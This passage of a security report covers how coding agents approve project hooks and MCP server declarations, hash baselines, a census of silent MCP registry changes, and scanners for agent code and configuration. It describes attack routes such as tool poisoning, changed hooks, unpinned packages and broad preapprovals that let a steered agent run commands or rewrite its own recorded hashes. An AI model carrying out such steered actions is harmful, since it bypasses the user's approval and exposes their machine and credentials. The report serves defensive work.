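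Mindgard argues that approval should apply to the content the agent will run rather than to the folder. Users can't see from the dialog that they are approving every future change, including changes by people who haven't joined the project yet. Code reviewers may overlook one changed word in a settings file, or not know that the word starts a program. Mindgard also expects that tying approval to content would add few prompts, because project settings rarely change.

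The argument about scope is stronger, because a person can't sensibly approve a command that nobody has written yet, and a company that relies on code review needs reviewers who know which files can start programs. It is less certain how often people would see a new approval prompt, since Mindgard gives no measurements. Still, other products do ask for approval again after a change. Cursor once tied approval to an MCP server's name, so a changed command kept the old approval, but its developers fixed this within 13 days of the report. Microsoft's VS Code editor asks users to confirm their trust after a server's configuration changes.

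### What the products now check

Codex has since adopted part of Mindgard's proposal. Datadog Security Labs reports that from version 0.129.0, Codex takes a fingerprint of each hook's exact definition and skips the hook until the user has reviewed it. OpenAI's *Hooks* confirms that new and changed hooks need review. Codex doesn't require this review for hooks that an administrator manages, which company policy makes trusted, or for runs in which the user deliberately turns it off.

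Google's *Gemini CLI hooks* describes a similar check in Google's coding agent. If a hook's name or command changes, for example when a developer downloads a new version of the project, the agent treats it as new and warns the user before running it.

| Product | When a project's hook changes | When a project's MCP server declaration changes |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | Skips it until the user reviews it | No separate review |
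| Gemini CLI | Warns the user before running it | No separate review |
| Claude Code | No equivalent review | No separate review |

For Gemini CLI and Claude Code, the last column comes from Mindgard's tests in February 2026, and either product may have changed since. For Codex, Datadog Security Labs reported in August 2026 that a project's local MCP server started once the user had trusted the project, before the first request. Codex asked for a second decision only about hooks.

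The reviews of hooks weaken the companies' objections. If trust in a folder covered all later changes, there would be no reason to ask the user about a changed hook. An MCP declaration can also start a program, so there is equally good reason to ask about a changed declaration.

Checking a hook's definition can also miss an attack, because the definition may be a single line that runs a script, and an attacker can rewrite the script without changing that line. Datadog Security Labs notes that Codex's review doesn't cover the contents of such scripts.

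### How to check for change

An owner can run these checks without waiting for vendors to add them. The method below extends Mindgard's proposal to cover packages and remote servers as well as a project's files.

1. **List what can affect the agent.** Besides hooks, skills and MCP declarations, Datadog Security Labs names editor tasks, environment settings, startup files and ordinary programs inside the project. The list should also include settings that apply to the user's whole computer, which the file in the Downloads case altered.
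2. **Review the items and record a baseline.** The baseline is a saved copy of what the reviewer approved, with a hash of each file and of every script the files refer to.
3. **Pin what comes from outside.** For a package, this means one exact version and the package's hash. For a remote server, it means the approved address and a saved copy of its tool definitions.
4. **Compare before use.** A program calculates the hashes again and requests each server's current tool list. It also looks for files that someone has added or removed.
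5. **Hold anything that differs.** The changed part doesn't load until a person has seen the old and new versions side by side, along with who made the change. If the reviewer approves it, the new version replaces the old one in the baseline.

A hash is a short value that a program calculates from a file. The SHA-256 method, which Mindgard recommends, produces 256 bits whatever the file's size. The same file always gives the same value, while changing one character gives a completely different one. In symbols, the agent may load a file x only if

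SHA-256(x now) = SHA-256(x when approved)

Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. The hash doesn't show what changed, so the reviewer also needs the saved copy. For tool definitions, the program should sort the tools into a fixed order before calculating the hash. Otherwise, a server that lists the same tools in a different order will cause an alert.

If a declaration accepts the newest version of a package, the file's hash stays the same when the developer releases a new version, even though the agent now runs different code. Pinning the version prevents this, but it also holds back security fixes until someone reviews the update and changes the pin. Pinning can't control a remote server's code, because the operator can replace that code at any time.

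The baseline has to be stored where the agent can't modify it. Otherwise, an attacker who steers the agent could change both a file and its recorded hash. NVIDIA recommends limiting which files an agent can write, enforcing the integrity of files such as AGENTS.md with security software or central management, and setting alerts for unexpected changes.

The timing of the comparison also matters. A check at the start of a session would catch the changed command in Mindgard's example. It would be too early in NVIDIA's experiment, where the library wrote the file after the session had begun, so the owner would also need write protection or a second check before the agent reads the file. In the Downloads case, the folder would probably have no baseline, so the check would have to treat any unknown instruction file as unapproved. Comparing the computer's Codex settings with a baseline would reveal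 the added server, but perhaps only after the server had started.

### A census of changes in MCP servers

The amount of work these checks create depends on how often the checked items change. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, measured this for the official public registry of MCP servers, using all 21,643 servers listed in August 2026 and 72,606 version records going back to September 2025. Versions could be compared for the 8,900 servers that had published more than one.

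He compared every version of the 8,900 servers with the next one, 37,160 pairs in all. He checked each server's general description, the packages it names and its remote addresses. He called a change silent if the server's identifiers stayed the same while its meaning or destination changed, as when a developer rewrites the description or moves the server to another host. The new version record is public, but a user who has already installed the server gets no notice.

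| Change between versions | Servers | Share of the 8,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Any change | 4,547 | 51.1% |
| At least one silent change | About 3,610 | 40.6% |
| Description rewritten | 3,242 | 36.4% |
| Package added | 991 | 11.1% |
| Remote address added | 924 | 10.4% |
| Package removed | 840 | 9.4% |
| Remote address removed | 586 | 6.6% |
| Remote address moved to another host | 370 | 4.2% |

A server can appear in several rows. About nine in ten servers with a silent change had a rewritten description, and many of those edits may be corrections or better wording. These descriptions cover whole servers and are written for people browsing the registry. They are not the tool descriptions that go into the model's context. The registry doesn't store tool definitions, so the census couldn't measure changes to them, which matter most for tool poisoning. The true rate of change for these servers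 is therefore probably higher than 51.1%.

The 370 servers that moved to another host, 1.7% of all servers in the registry, are a more serious concern. An agent connected to one of them might send its requests, and any data in them, to a different machine under the same server name. Kraishan doesn't claim that any of the moves was malicious and expects most were routine. A few developers publish many versions a day, but limiting each server to 20 comparisons barely changed the result.

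Half of the servers that changed did so within a day of the starting point, and the median gap between changed versions was also one day. Kraishan concludes that a typical review at installation describes a server that had already changed the same day. This is probably an overstatement, because the data record when versions came out, not when people installed them. Developers often correct mistakes just after a first release, so someone who installs a server months later may find it much more stable.

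The number of changes is also relevant to OpenAI's concern about approval fatigue. Kraishan counted 16,627 change events, just under two per server over at most a year. An owner who uses ten typical servers might have about twenty changes to review over that time, and fewer if the check ignores the registry's general descriptions. Changes to tool definitions would add an unknown number more.

The census also found that servers with silent changes were more likely to have security weaknesses. Kraishan scanned the source code of 6,699 of the servers with several versions, and those with silent changes had 2.96 times the odds of a serious finding. Odds are the number of servers with a finding divided by the number without one, so this doesn't mean they were three times as likely to have one. For example, if 8% of the stable servers had a serious finding, about 20% of those with silent changes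 would.

This doesn't show that changes cause weaknesses. Kraishan suggests that both come from less careful development. Project size could also explain the link, because larger projects had more findings in his data and may change more often, and the comparison doesn't adjust for size. When he checked a sample of the scanner's alerts by hand, only 56% were real problems. A reviewer could still use frequent silent changes to decide which servers to examine first, since the registry's history is public and takes much less work to read than the code. Popularity is less useful for this, because a server's GitHub star count had almost no correlation with its number of findings.

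Kraishan recommends that the registry store a version history for tool definitions, publish the differences between versions in machine-readable form, and require users to consent again when a server moves to another host. Until the registry does this, the user's software can record a server's host and package hash at first use and report any later change.

### What a difference proves

A changed hash proves that the file is no longer the one the reviewer approved. It doesn't show who changed the file, why they did it or whether the new version is dangerous. Suppose a company's agents go through 2,000 changes in a year, of which two are malicious. A complete check will correctly flag all 2,000 changes, but as a detector of attacks it has a recall of 100% and a precision of 0.1%.

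The reviewer therefore has to look at what each change does. A new command, a new destination for data or a wider preapproval deserves attention first, because each can cause harm without any further mistake by the model. If a server has moved to another host, the reviewer can ask the developer to confirm the move, using a contact address recorded beforehand. A message on the new host proves little, since an attacker who took over the server would also control what appears there.

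A matching hash shows only that the file has not changed since it was approved. If the approved version was malicious, as in the coding challenge, it will keep passing the check. Datadog Security Labs therefore recommends opening unfamiliar projects in a disposable environment without sensitive credentials, even if a quick review finds nothing wrong.

An unchanged tool definition offers less assurance than an unchanged file, because the code behind the tool can change while its definition stays the same. Comparing definitions would have revealed the malicious server in Invariant Labs' WhatsApp demonstration, which changed its description after installation. The comparison would not reveal false error messages like those in Li and Gao's tests.

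## How a scanner finds flaws in agent code and configuration files

If the review that approved a baseline missed a flaw, the baseline contains that flaw. That first review may take a person days in a project with hundreds of files, so many teams use a scanner for part of it. Scanners for ordinary code are well established, but they mostly ignore the prompts, tool declarations and permissions that an agent project also contains.

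Agent Audit, an open-source scanner from the University of Southern California, checks both an agent's code and its configuration files. In *Agent Audit*, published in March 2026, Zhang, Nian and Zhao describe how the scanner works and how well it did on a benchmark they built.

### From files to findings

Consider a shop whose agent answers questions about orders. The project has a Python file with the agent's tools, another that assembles the system prompt, an mcp.json that declares a file server, and a script that starts everything. Agent Audit processes the project in three stages:

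1. It sorts the files by type and sends each one to the scanners that can read it. Python files go to the code scanner and JSON or YAML settings go to the MCP scanner, while the secret scanner reads every file.
2. Four scanners run in parallel. They look for dangerous operations in code, for credentials, for risky MCP settings, and for excessive privileges on the machine.
3. A rule engine merges the results. It assigns 73 kinds of pattern to 57 rules, removes duplicates and gives each finding a confidence score.

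The developer can read the findings in a terminal or export them in a standard format that lets GitHub and code editors show each one beside the affected line. A scan of about 22,000 lines took 0.87 seconds, so a team can run one on every change. The rules cover all ten OWASP risks, but unevenly, with ten rules for the supply chain and only one for communication between agents.

### Taint analysis

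The code scanner relies mainly on taint analysis, which traces untrusted input from where it enters a program (the source) to an operation where it could do harm (the sink). The method is much older than AI agents, but agents add a new kind of source. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) points out that a language model can supply untrusted input to existing software. Anyone who steers the model can influence the inputs to its tool calls, even if the user is honest.

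The shop's order tool takes an order number and looks it up in a database. Agent Audit would analyze it as follows:

1. **Find the sources.** The order number is an input to a function, so the scanner marks it as tainted. It does the same with a model's answers and with data from web requests.
2. **Follow the data.** The function inserts the number into the text of a database query, so the query is now tainted too.
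3. **Look for sanitization**, meaning a step that makes the value safe. The function could, for example, pass the number to the database separately from the query, so that the database can't mistake it for a command.
4. **Check the sinks.** The scanner determines whether a tainted value can reach a database query, a system command or a function that runs text as code.

If an untrusted number reaches a database query without sanitization, a scanner that uses taint analysis reports a flaw. One of the database tools in Unit 42's investment assistant had this flaw. Another tool didn't check whose record it returned. Taint analysis would probably miss that flaw, because a number can be passed to the database safely and still retrieve another customer's record. To detect the missing check, a scanner would need the rule that customers may see only their own transactions.

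Agent Audit also flags code that inserts a user's text into the system prompt, among the developer's own instructions. It identifies the functions that a model can call as tools by recognizing 12 ways developers mark them, including those of the frameworks LangChain and CrewAI.

### Secrets, MCP settings and privileges

The secret scanner first searches for text that looks like a key, token or database connection string, using more than 40 patterns. Many matches are placeholders that a developer left for others to fill in. To discard these, the scanner measures how random the text is with a formula called Shannon entropy:

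H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the text made up of character i. A placeholder of eight identical letters has an entropy of 0, while a key that uses all 16 hexadecimal digits equally often has an entropy of 4 bits per character. Finally, the scanner assigns lower confidence to matches from test and example files.

The MCP scanner reads nine configuration formats, including those of Claude Desktop, VS Code and Cursor. It parses them as structured settings, so it can tell which server a folder or a key belongs to. It has 11 rules:

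| What the rule looks for | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Overly broad file access | A steered agent could read or change files unrelated to its task |
| Unverified server source | Nobody may have checked who supplies the code |
| Sensitive environment variables | The server receives keys that it could leak |
| No sandbox | A flaw in the server could expose the whole machine |
| No authentication | Strangers may be able to call the server's tools |
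| Insecure schemas | A tool may accept inputs its developer never intended |
| Too many servers | Each one adds tools, descriptions and another party to trust |
| Similar tool names on different servers | One server's tool may take the place of another's |
| Poisoned tool descriptions | The model may follow instructions hidden in them |
| Argument injection | An attacker may influence what a tool receives |
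| Changes since a saved baseline | The earlier approval may no longer apply |

The project's guide, Agent Audit's *agent-audit*, also lists package versions that aren't pinned among the problems it detects.

Agent Audit checks tool descriptions with a separate command that connects to a running server and requests its tool list. It searches the descriptions for instructions that override others, addresses that could receive data, and attempts to influence other tools. It also compares tool names across servers by counting how many single-character edits would turn one name into another. The command never calls a tool, but connecting to a local server starts its program, so a reviewer who doesn't trust a server should run the command in an isolated environment.

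The privilege scanner's five rules cover background processes with too many privileges, administrator rights without a password, a Linux permission that grants nearly full control of the system, access to the system's store of credentials, and programs that start without a sandbox. Build scripts often do some of these things legitimately, so the scanner assigns lower confidence to findings in them.

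### How the confidence score works

Users soon stop paying attention to a scanner that reports every suspicious line, so Agent Audit scores each finding and assigns it to one of four tiers: BLOCK from 0.92, WARN from 0.60, INFO from 0.30, and SUPPRESSED below 0.30. A finding inside a tool function starts at 0.90 because a model may supply the input, while one in ordinary code starts at 0.55. If the scanner detects sanitization, it multiplies the score by 0.20.

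| Finding | Score | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| In a tool function, no sanitization | 0.90 | WARN |
| In ordinary code, no sanitization | 0.55 | INFO |
| In a tool function, with sanitization | 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18 | SUPPRESSED |
| In ordinary code, with sanitization | 0.55 × 0.20 = 0.11 | SUPPRESSED |

If the shop's order tool puts the number straight into the query, the finding therefore starts as a warning, just short of BLOCK. More than 20 further adjustments can raise or lower the score. But a sample report in the project's guide starts the BLOCK tier at 90%, which would put the same finding in that top tier without any adjustment.

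Zhang, Nian and Zhao set the thresholds by experiment, not from a formal model, so the scores aren't probabilities, and 0.90 doesn't mean that nine in ten such findings are real. Suppression can also hide real flaws from the developer. If the scanner mistakes a weak check for an adequate one, it lowers the flaw's score from 0.90 to 0.18.

### Results on the developers' benchmark

To test the scanner, its developers built Agent-Vuln-Bench, a set of 22 code and configuration samples in which experts marked 42 vulnerabilities. Some samples reproduce published flaws in LangChain, some follow patterns found in production agents, and others contain MCP attacks such as tool shadowing. A finding counts as correct if it gives the right file and line.

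Agent Audit found 40 of the 42 vulnerabilities and raised six false alarms:

Recall = 40 / (40 + 2) = 95.2%

Precision = 40 / (40 + 6) = 87.0%

The two flaws the scanner missed were a credential in a Markdown document and a background process in a sample that was mostly TypeScript and Markdown. The developers attribute the second miss to a rule they hadn't implemented, although they list that rule among the privilege scanner's five. All six false alarms came from MCP rules that flagged safe settings.

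The developers ran two general-purpose code scanners on the same samples. Bandit checks Python code for common security mistakes, and Semgrep matches patterns in more than 30 languages. Zhang, Nian and colleagues (2026), in the conference version of *Agent Audit*, give recall for each group of vulnerabilities, which converts to these counts:

| Scanner | Injection and code execution (19) | MCP and components (9) | Data and authentication (14) | Total (42) | False alarms |
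|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Audit | 19 | 9 | 12 | 40 | 6 |
| Semgrep | 9 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Bandit | 11 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 0 |

The general scanners found about half of the injection flaws, which resemble flaws in any other program, but almost none of the flaws in the other two groups. Agent Audit's lead therefore comes mostly from rules that the general scanners lack, and less from better code analysis. The general scanners also raised no false alarms, so a team can run one of them alongside Agent Audit with little downside.

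The paper's results for Bandit contain an error. They list 11 hits and 26 misses, which add up to 37 vulnerabilities instead of 42, and the reported recall of 29.7% is 11 divided by 37. The developers seem to have enlarged the benchmark without updating Bandit's misses. Agent Audit's website, *Security linting for AI agents*, gives Bandit the same recall on an older set of 19 samples, and all three scanners' recall figures there are consistent with a total of 37 vulnerabilities. Out of 42, Bandit's recall is 26.2%, which doesn't change the comparison.

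### How far to trust a small benchmark

With only 42 vulnerabilities, each one changes recall by 2.4 percentage points. Even if they were a random sample of flaws in agent projects, the 95% confidence interval would be about 84% to 99% for recall and about 74% to 94% for precision. The real uncertainty is larger because the sample isn't random.

The bigger problem is that the same people wrote the rules and chose the test. Even without intending to cheat, developers will write rules for the flaws they consider important and put the same flaws in the benchmark. The result shows that Agent Audit detects the kinds of flaws it was designed for, but it is much weaker evidence about flaws its developers didn't think of. Precision may also be lower in real projects, where flaws are rarer than in samples chosen for their vulnerabilities.

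Agent Audit did much worse in an outside test. *AgentLens* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared three tools on Langflow, a popular program for building agents. The researchers' own tool found 11 vulnerabilities and an older one called AgentFuzz found three, but they could confirm none from Agent Audit's findings. They had an interest in a good result for their tool. They also applied a stricter standard, counting a vulnerability only if they could trigger it in the running agent, whereas Agent-Vuln-Bench counts a dangerous line even if no attacker can reach it. Still, the Langflow result shows that 95% recall on 22 samples is weak evidence that a scanner will find vulnerabilities in a large real program.

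USC's *agent-audit* reports that Agent Audit scanned 18,899 skills from the ClawHub marketplace in March 2026 and produced 13,947 findings, 1,996 of them in the BLOCK tier. The project's guide reports 80% precision on these skills. If that applies to all the findings, about 2,800 were false alarms.

### ClawAudit and the gaps in general rules

Agent Audit examines projects that developers build with agent frameworks. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, June 2026), by a different team, examines the scaffolding of a finished product, OpenClaw. Scaffolding is the code that builds prompts, loads skills, writes to memory and checks permissions, and it runs with all the privileges of the user who starts it. If the scaffolding checks a permission only after carrying out the action, even a model that behaves perfectly doesn't fix the flaw.

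The team's system, ClawAudit, extends two existing scanners. It adds 47 rules to Semgrep and 30 to CodeQL, which turns a program into a database and runs queries on it. To test the rules, the team collected 602 security advisories (public notices of flaws) that OpenClaw's maintainers had published between January and May 2026. For 446 of these, the team could recover the vulnerable code in a language the scanners support. The resulting benchmark, OpenClawBench, is about ten times the size of Agent-Vuln-Bench.

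The test is also better designed. The team wrote the rules using only the 229 advisories from before April 1. They collected the other 217 after finishing the rules and ran the test on them once, so they couldn't fit the rules to the test, even unintentionally.

| Analyzer | Recall with its own rules | Recall with ClawAudit's rules added |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep Pro | 21.7% (47 of 217) | 66.8% (145 of 217) |
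| CodeQL | 13.8% (30 of 217) | 75.1% (163 of 217) |

The analyzers' own rules did about as badly on the older advisories, where Semgrep's found 25.3% and CodeQL's found 12.2%. ClawAudit's recall was also similar on both sets, so its rules had captured recurring mistakes and not just the details of known cases. But all the advisories concern one product, and the team hasn't tested the rules on another agent.

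Semgrep applied about 2,815 general rules, but they failed because they were written mainly for web applications, where untrusted data arrives in a web request and does harm in a database query or a page. In an agent, untrusted data may arrive in a tool's output or a skill's description and do harm in a prompt or a memory entry. The general rules don't recognize most of those places.

General rules also can't identify the code that makes an operation safe. Many of ClawAudit's rules flag a risky operation if the surrounding function contains no suitable check, such as one that keeps a file path inside the allowed folder. In an agent's code, this check is often a helper function that the developers wrote and named themselves. ClawAudit's rules list typical names for these helpers, but a general rule would not normally recognize them as safeguards.

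The benefit of ClawAudit's rules is clearest for file shortcuts that lead outside a permitted folder. Semgrep's own rules found none of the 15 advisories on this problem, and CodeQL's found three. With ClawAudit's rules, each analyzer found 13.

Some flaws remained hard to find because the vulnerable code looks correct. For example, a list of forbidden commands that is missing an entry looks just like a complete one. ClawAudit raised recall on incomplete lists from 12.5% to only 37.5% with Semgrep and 50% with CodeQL. To do much better, a scanner would need a separate statement of what the list should contain.

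### What higher recall costs

Zhang, Li and colleagues measure ClawAudit's recall generously. They count an advisory as found if the scanner raises any alert, even an unrelated one, in any file that the developers changed to fix the flaw. A scanner that flagged every file would therefore reach 100% recall. The researchers chose this method because a fix often moves code around, which makes matching by line unreliable, and they acknowledge that it can overcount.

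The team therefore also ran the rules on the current version of OpenClaw, which has 16,433 files. Semgrep raised 3,473 alerts and CodeQL raised 3,756. A reviewer checked 25 alerts from each tool, and only three in each sample matched the problem the rule describes, a precision of 12%. The samples are small, so the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 24%. At five minutes per alert, checking Semgrep's alerts alone would take about 290 hours.

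The six correct alerts came from six different narrow rules. The rules that raised the most alerts produced no correct ones in the sample. Many of these rules use a variable's name to decide whether its data is untrusted, so they also flag trusted settings with similar names. A team with limited time could start with the narrow rules and add the broad ones once it can combine them with taint analysis.

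A second benchmark shows how little some simple scanners add over flagging everything. *CatchBench* (2026) tested scanners on 1,187 agent configurations, where the task was to pick out excessive capabilities. It measures them by F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Flagging every capability gave an F1 of 0.601. A scanner that combined five simple text rules reached 0.654, with a recall of 91%. These figures imply that the rules raised precision only from about 43% to 51%, while missing 9% of the excessive capabilities. A language model acting as judge scored 0.695. The reference answers came from other language models, so they may contain errors. Agent Audit's F1 was 0.909 on its developers' benchmark, but the tasks and samples are too different to rank the scanners.

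### Flows across functions

Agent Audit's taint analysis tracks data only within a single function. If the shop's developer moves the database query into a separate helper function, the scanner no longer connects the order number to the query. Developers often split code this way, usually to make it easier to read.

Other scanners can follow such flows. *Unsafe by Flow* (Hou, Zhao and Wang, 2026) presents one for MCP servers, called MCP-BiFlow. It must first find where each tool begins in the code, which is difficult because servers declare tools in different ways. Of the 100 Python servers the researchers examined, 54 declared their tools in the most direct way. Many of the others used a shared function that receives every call and passes it on, or a construction of their own. A general analyzer that misses a tool's starting point does not trace the data from there.

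MCP-BiFlow traces data from a tool's inputs to dangerous operations, and from outside content to the result the model will read. It found 30 of 32 known vulnerabilities, more than CodeQL, Semgrep and two other scanners. On 15,452 real servers, it reported 549 groups of candidate flaws, and manual review confirmed 118 vulnerable paths in 87 servers.

Some connections don't appear as function calls. When one agent hands a task to another, or two agents share a memory, the project's code only declares the link and the framework moves the data. *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) models these declarations for five frameworks and draws a graph of the agents, prompts, memories and tools in a project. The method flagged 238 of 5,399 Python projects (4.4%) as ones where text from a prompt could reach a sensitive tool.

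The researchers checked 100 of the scanner's reports and confirmed 73. In 25 of the 27 false alarms, the scanner traced a real path but overstated the danger of the operation at the end, for example by reporting a file read as a deletion. The researchers also checked 100 agents that had powerful tools but no report, and found nine risks the scanner had missed.

### Other languages

A taint analyzer has to parse the structure of code in each language it covers. Agent Audit parses Python this way, but it only searches JavaScript and TypeScript for suspicious text. Many agents and MCP servers, including OpenClaw, use those two languages.

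*Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) reports a small experiment with a different scanner on nine deliberately vulnerable MCP servers. The scanner's static check detected both of the Python servers but none of the seven in JavaScript, because it couldn't properly parse that language. Running the servers in a sandbox and observing their behavior detected all nine. An owner who sees an empty report should therefore first check whether the scanner could read the project's files.

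### Behavior that appears only at run time

Even a scanner that followed every flow in every language would detect only what a configuration permits. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) gives the example of an agent that issues refunds. A static check can show that the agent can pay before anyone confirms the item was returned, and the owner can fix that before the agent goes live. The check can't show whether the agent will ever pay too early, because that depends on the model's output in a particular conversation.

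Other failures leave no trace in the files because each step is allowed. A purchasing agent might make ten purchases that are each within its limit but together exceed the user's budget. A calendar agent might find a free hour early in a conversation and book it after someone else has taken it. Catching either failure requires a program that records the agent's actions and checks each new one against the earlier ones.

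## What a review of 3,171 public repositories found

A benchmark measures how well a scanner finds flaws that experts have already marked, but not how often developers make those mistakes. In September 2026, a Red Hat study used an open-source scanner to look for problems in the agent configurations of 3,171 public GitHub repositories, without running any of the code.

Of the complete setups, 15.4% had at least one of three exposures: an MCP package without a fixed version, broad permission to run commands, or a skill that preapproves broad use of tools.

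### The repositories

The researchers searched for repositories that visibly offer an agent configuration. They left out those with only instruction files or very little configuration, and used approximate rules to remove duplicates. Of the remaining repositories, 2,660 were assembled setups, which combine parts such as instruction files, skills, MCP declarations and settings. The other 511 were skill collections, which publish skills for others to install.

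Skill collections by definition contain no MCP declarations, hooks or settings files. A collection can't have an unpinned MCP package, so the absence of such findings doesn't mean that collections are safer.

How the researchers chose repositories also affects the rates for setups. A project with only an AGENTS.md file has no MCP declaration to get wrong, so including such projects would have lowered the rates. Private company configurations may differ from public ones. An abandoned experiment counts as much as a setup that thousands of people have copied, and a large repository has more places for mistakes than a small one. The researchers therefore give no confidence intervals and don't extend their percentages to agent projects in general.

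### From alerts to findings

The original review had four stages:

1. The scanner applied fixed rules to the files, covering 31 categories of possible problem.
2. A second program checked the scanner's findings by deriving them again from the same files.
3. A language model judged findings in context, including whether a maintainer would want to fix the problem.
4. One of the study's authors judged cases by hand, and the researchers compared these verdicts with the earlier results.

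The researchers later compared some of the rules with the documentation of the products that load these files, and found an error that both programs had made.

The researchers counted each category of problem at most once per repository, as one repository-category pair. For example, the scanner raised 961 alerts about unpinned MCP packages in 272 repositories, which count as 272 pairs. This keeps a few repositories with long lists of servers from dominating the results.

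### The three exposures

| Exposure | Setups | Share of all 2,660 setups | Share of setups with the relevant part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpinned MCP package | 260 | 9.8% | 24.5% of those with MCP configuration |
| Broad execution grant | 67 | 2.5% | Not reported |
| Broad skill preapproval | 101 | 3.8% | 5.1% of those with skills |
| At least one of the three | 409 | 15.4% | |

The first three rows add up to 428, only 19 more than the total of 409, so few setups had more than one of these exposures.

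Unpinned packages appeared in 9.8% of all setups and 24.5% of those with an MCP configuration. The overall rate is lower because most setups had no MCP configuration. The 24.5% figure is more relevant to a reviewer who is about to open a project's mcp.json.

The comparison between setups and collections also depends on the denominator. Broad skill preapprovals appeared in 5.1% of setups that contain skills, compared with 3.7% of collections. Including setups without skills lowers the setup rate to 3.8%, almost the same as the rate for collections.

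An attacker who takes over an MCP package developer's account could release a malicious version of the package and wait for agents whose configurations don't pin a version to download it.

Attackers have already compromised similar software. *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack* (Zanki, 2026) reports that two packages of MemOS, a memory framework for AI agents, installed programs that stole developers' secrets. One was a plugin for OpenClaw. Neither was an MCP server, but a compromised MCP server package could do the same.

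Pinning a server's own package doesn't necessarily pin the other packages it usually depends on. Zorz (2026) reports in *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* that pinned servers silently downloaded new dependencies in tests by the security company Corelight. The Red Hat researchers did not examine these dependencies, so some of the other 75.5% of setups with MCP configuration may also run code that changes without notice.

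**Broad execution grants** are preapprovals in a settings file that cover a wide range of commands. An attacker who has steered the agent, as in agentjacking, can make it run those commands without an approval prompt.

*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that skipping approval checks in six coding agents raised the attack success rate from 29.2% to 95.6%. A second model decided whether to approve requests in those tests, so the effect could be larger or smaller with human approvers.

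**Broad skill preapprovals.** A skill can list tools that the agent may use without asking. In Claude Code, this list goes in the "allowed-tools" field. Despite its name, the field only removes prompts for the listed tools, and every other tool remains available, according to Anthropic's documentation. An attacker who writes or alters a skill can therefore supply both the harmful instructions and the permission to carry them out. A legitimate skill can also help an attacker if the agent reads a hostile web page while the permission is active.

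Claude Code limits this exposure by ending the permission when the user sends the next message. For skills stored in a project, the permission also applies only after the user has trusted the folder. Anthropic advises reviewing a project's skills before trusting the folder, since a skill can grant itself broad access.

The Red Hat researchers recommend that maintainers pin package versions and limit each preapproval to the commands the task needs. They also want the products that load configurations to show which package version a declaration resolves to and what a permission actually allows. They haven't tested whether these changes reduce attacks.

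### Why the count fell from 678 to 475

The total number of flagged setups depends heavily on which categories the researchers include.

| What counts | Setups | Share of 2,660 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner output in all 31 categories | 678 | 25.5% | |
| Scanner output in six selected categories | 503 | 18.9% | −175 |
| After correcting a misread permission rule | 488 | 18.3% | −15 |
| After applying the decisions from the model-assisted review | 475 | 17.9% | −13 |

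The six selected categories are the three exposures and three kinds of missing information: a sub-agent without a description, a skill without the header that holds its basic details, and a skill without a description. Missing information can stop a sub-agent or skill from working properly, but it doesn't obviously help an attacker. Of the 475 setups with a problem, 66 had only missing information, and the other 409 had a security exposure. Of the 511 skill collections, 35 (6.8%) had a problem in at least one of the six categories, and 19 of those 35 had a broad preapproval.

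Selecting the categories removed 175 (86%) of the 203 setups that were dropped. The later correction and review changed the total much less.

The researchers had good reason to leave out some categories. One rule flagged repositories whose instruction files for different assistants didn't match, but developers may write different instructions on purpose. Another flagged incomplete MCP declarations, some of which were templates for users to fill in. In six such context-dependent categories, the model-assisted review accepted only 53 of 141 pairs (38%). In the six selected categories, 551 of 564 pairs (98%) remained after the correction and review. However, the researchers chose these categories using the same repositories, so the 98% might not hold for new repositories.

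Another rule, outside the 31 categories, looked for references to files that don't exist. It flagged 33.1% of setups and 64.0% of collections, so including it would have nearly doubled the final rate for setups. The researchers used a program to classify 112 of these alerts, and it labeled 42 as references to files the agent was supposed to create, such as a report that a skill tells it to write. No person separately checked these labels, but they suggest that many of the alerts were about normal behavior.

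### The permission rule that both programs misread

The correction that removed 15 setups concerned `find`, a standard program for searching files. With certain options, it can also delete files or run other programs, so the scanner treated a preapproval for `find` with any options as broad permission to run code.

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code makes an exception to this preapproval for uses of find that run commands, delete files or write files. In the mode where a person approves actions, it still asks before each of these. The preapproval lets the agent search without asking, but the scanner treated it as allowing much more.

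The second program didn't catch the error because it used the same mistaken rule. The two programs agreed on all 62 findings about `find`, and all 62 were wrong. They also agreed on 2,484 of the 2,485 findings that remain in the six categories. This agreement shows that both programs applied the rules consistently, but not that the rules describe the product correctly.

A reviewer can't assume that every such preapproval is narrow. For some tools that run commands inside a development environment, a similar preapproval in Claude Code covers any command that follows the tool's name. So two entries that look almost the same in a settings file can give the agent very different permissions.

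A setting's effect can also change between versions. Before version 2.1.257 of Claude Code, a project's own files could turn on a mode that skips permission prompts. The setting no longer has any effect in those files, but a scanner could still flag it as dangerous. Another mode, "dontAsk", sounds just as permissive but blocks any action that would need approval. The Red Hat researchers excluded both settings from their totals.

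The review recommends testing a scanner's rules against how each product version behaves, including its documented exceptions. The review did not test all the other permission patterns it studied, so some of its remaining findings on broad permissions could contain similar errors.

### Three layers of evidence

The find error shows why a line in a file isn't enough to establish a risk. Even if a repository's settings preapprove every command the machine can execute, whether anyone is in danger depends on the answers to three separate questions.

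| Layer | Question | Evidence needed | What the Red Hat study did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Does the file contain the setting? | The file | Measured it |
| Meaning | What does the client, the product that loads the file, do with the setting? | Documentation and tests for that version | Partly checked it, using documentation |
| Use | Does someone run an agent with the setting, and what else limits that agent? | The actual deployment | Did not measure it |

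A setting can have a clear meaning but make no difference in a particular deployment. In Claude Code, rules that block an action or require a prompt always take priority over rules that allow it, even when the allowing rule is more specific, so a company's own settings can override a broad preapproval in a downloaded project. A sandbox may also keep the preapproved commands away from anything valuable. On another developer's machine, the same preapproval could let an agent use the keys to a company's customer database without asking.

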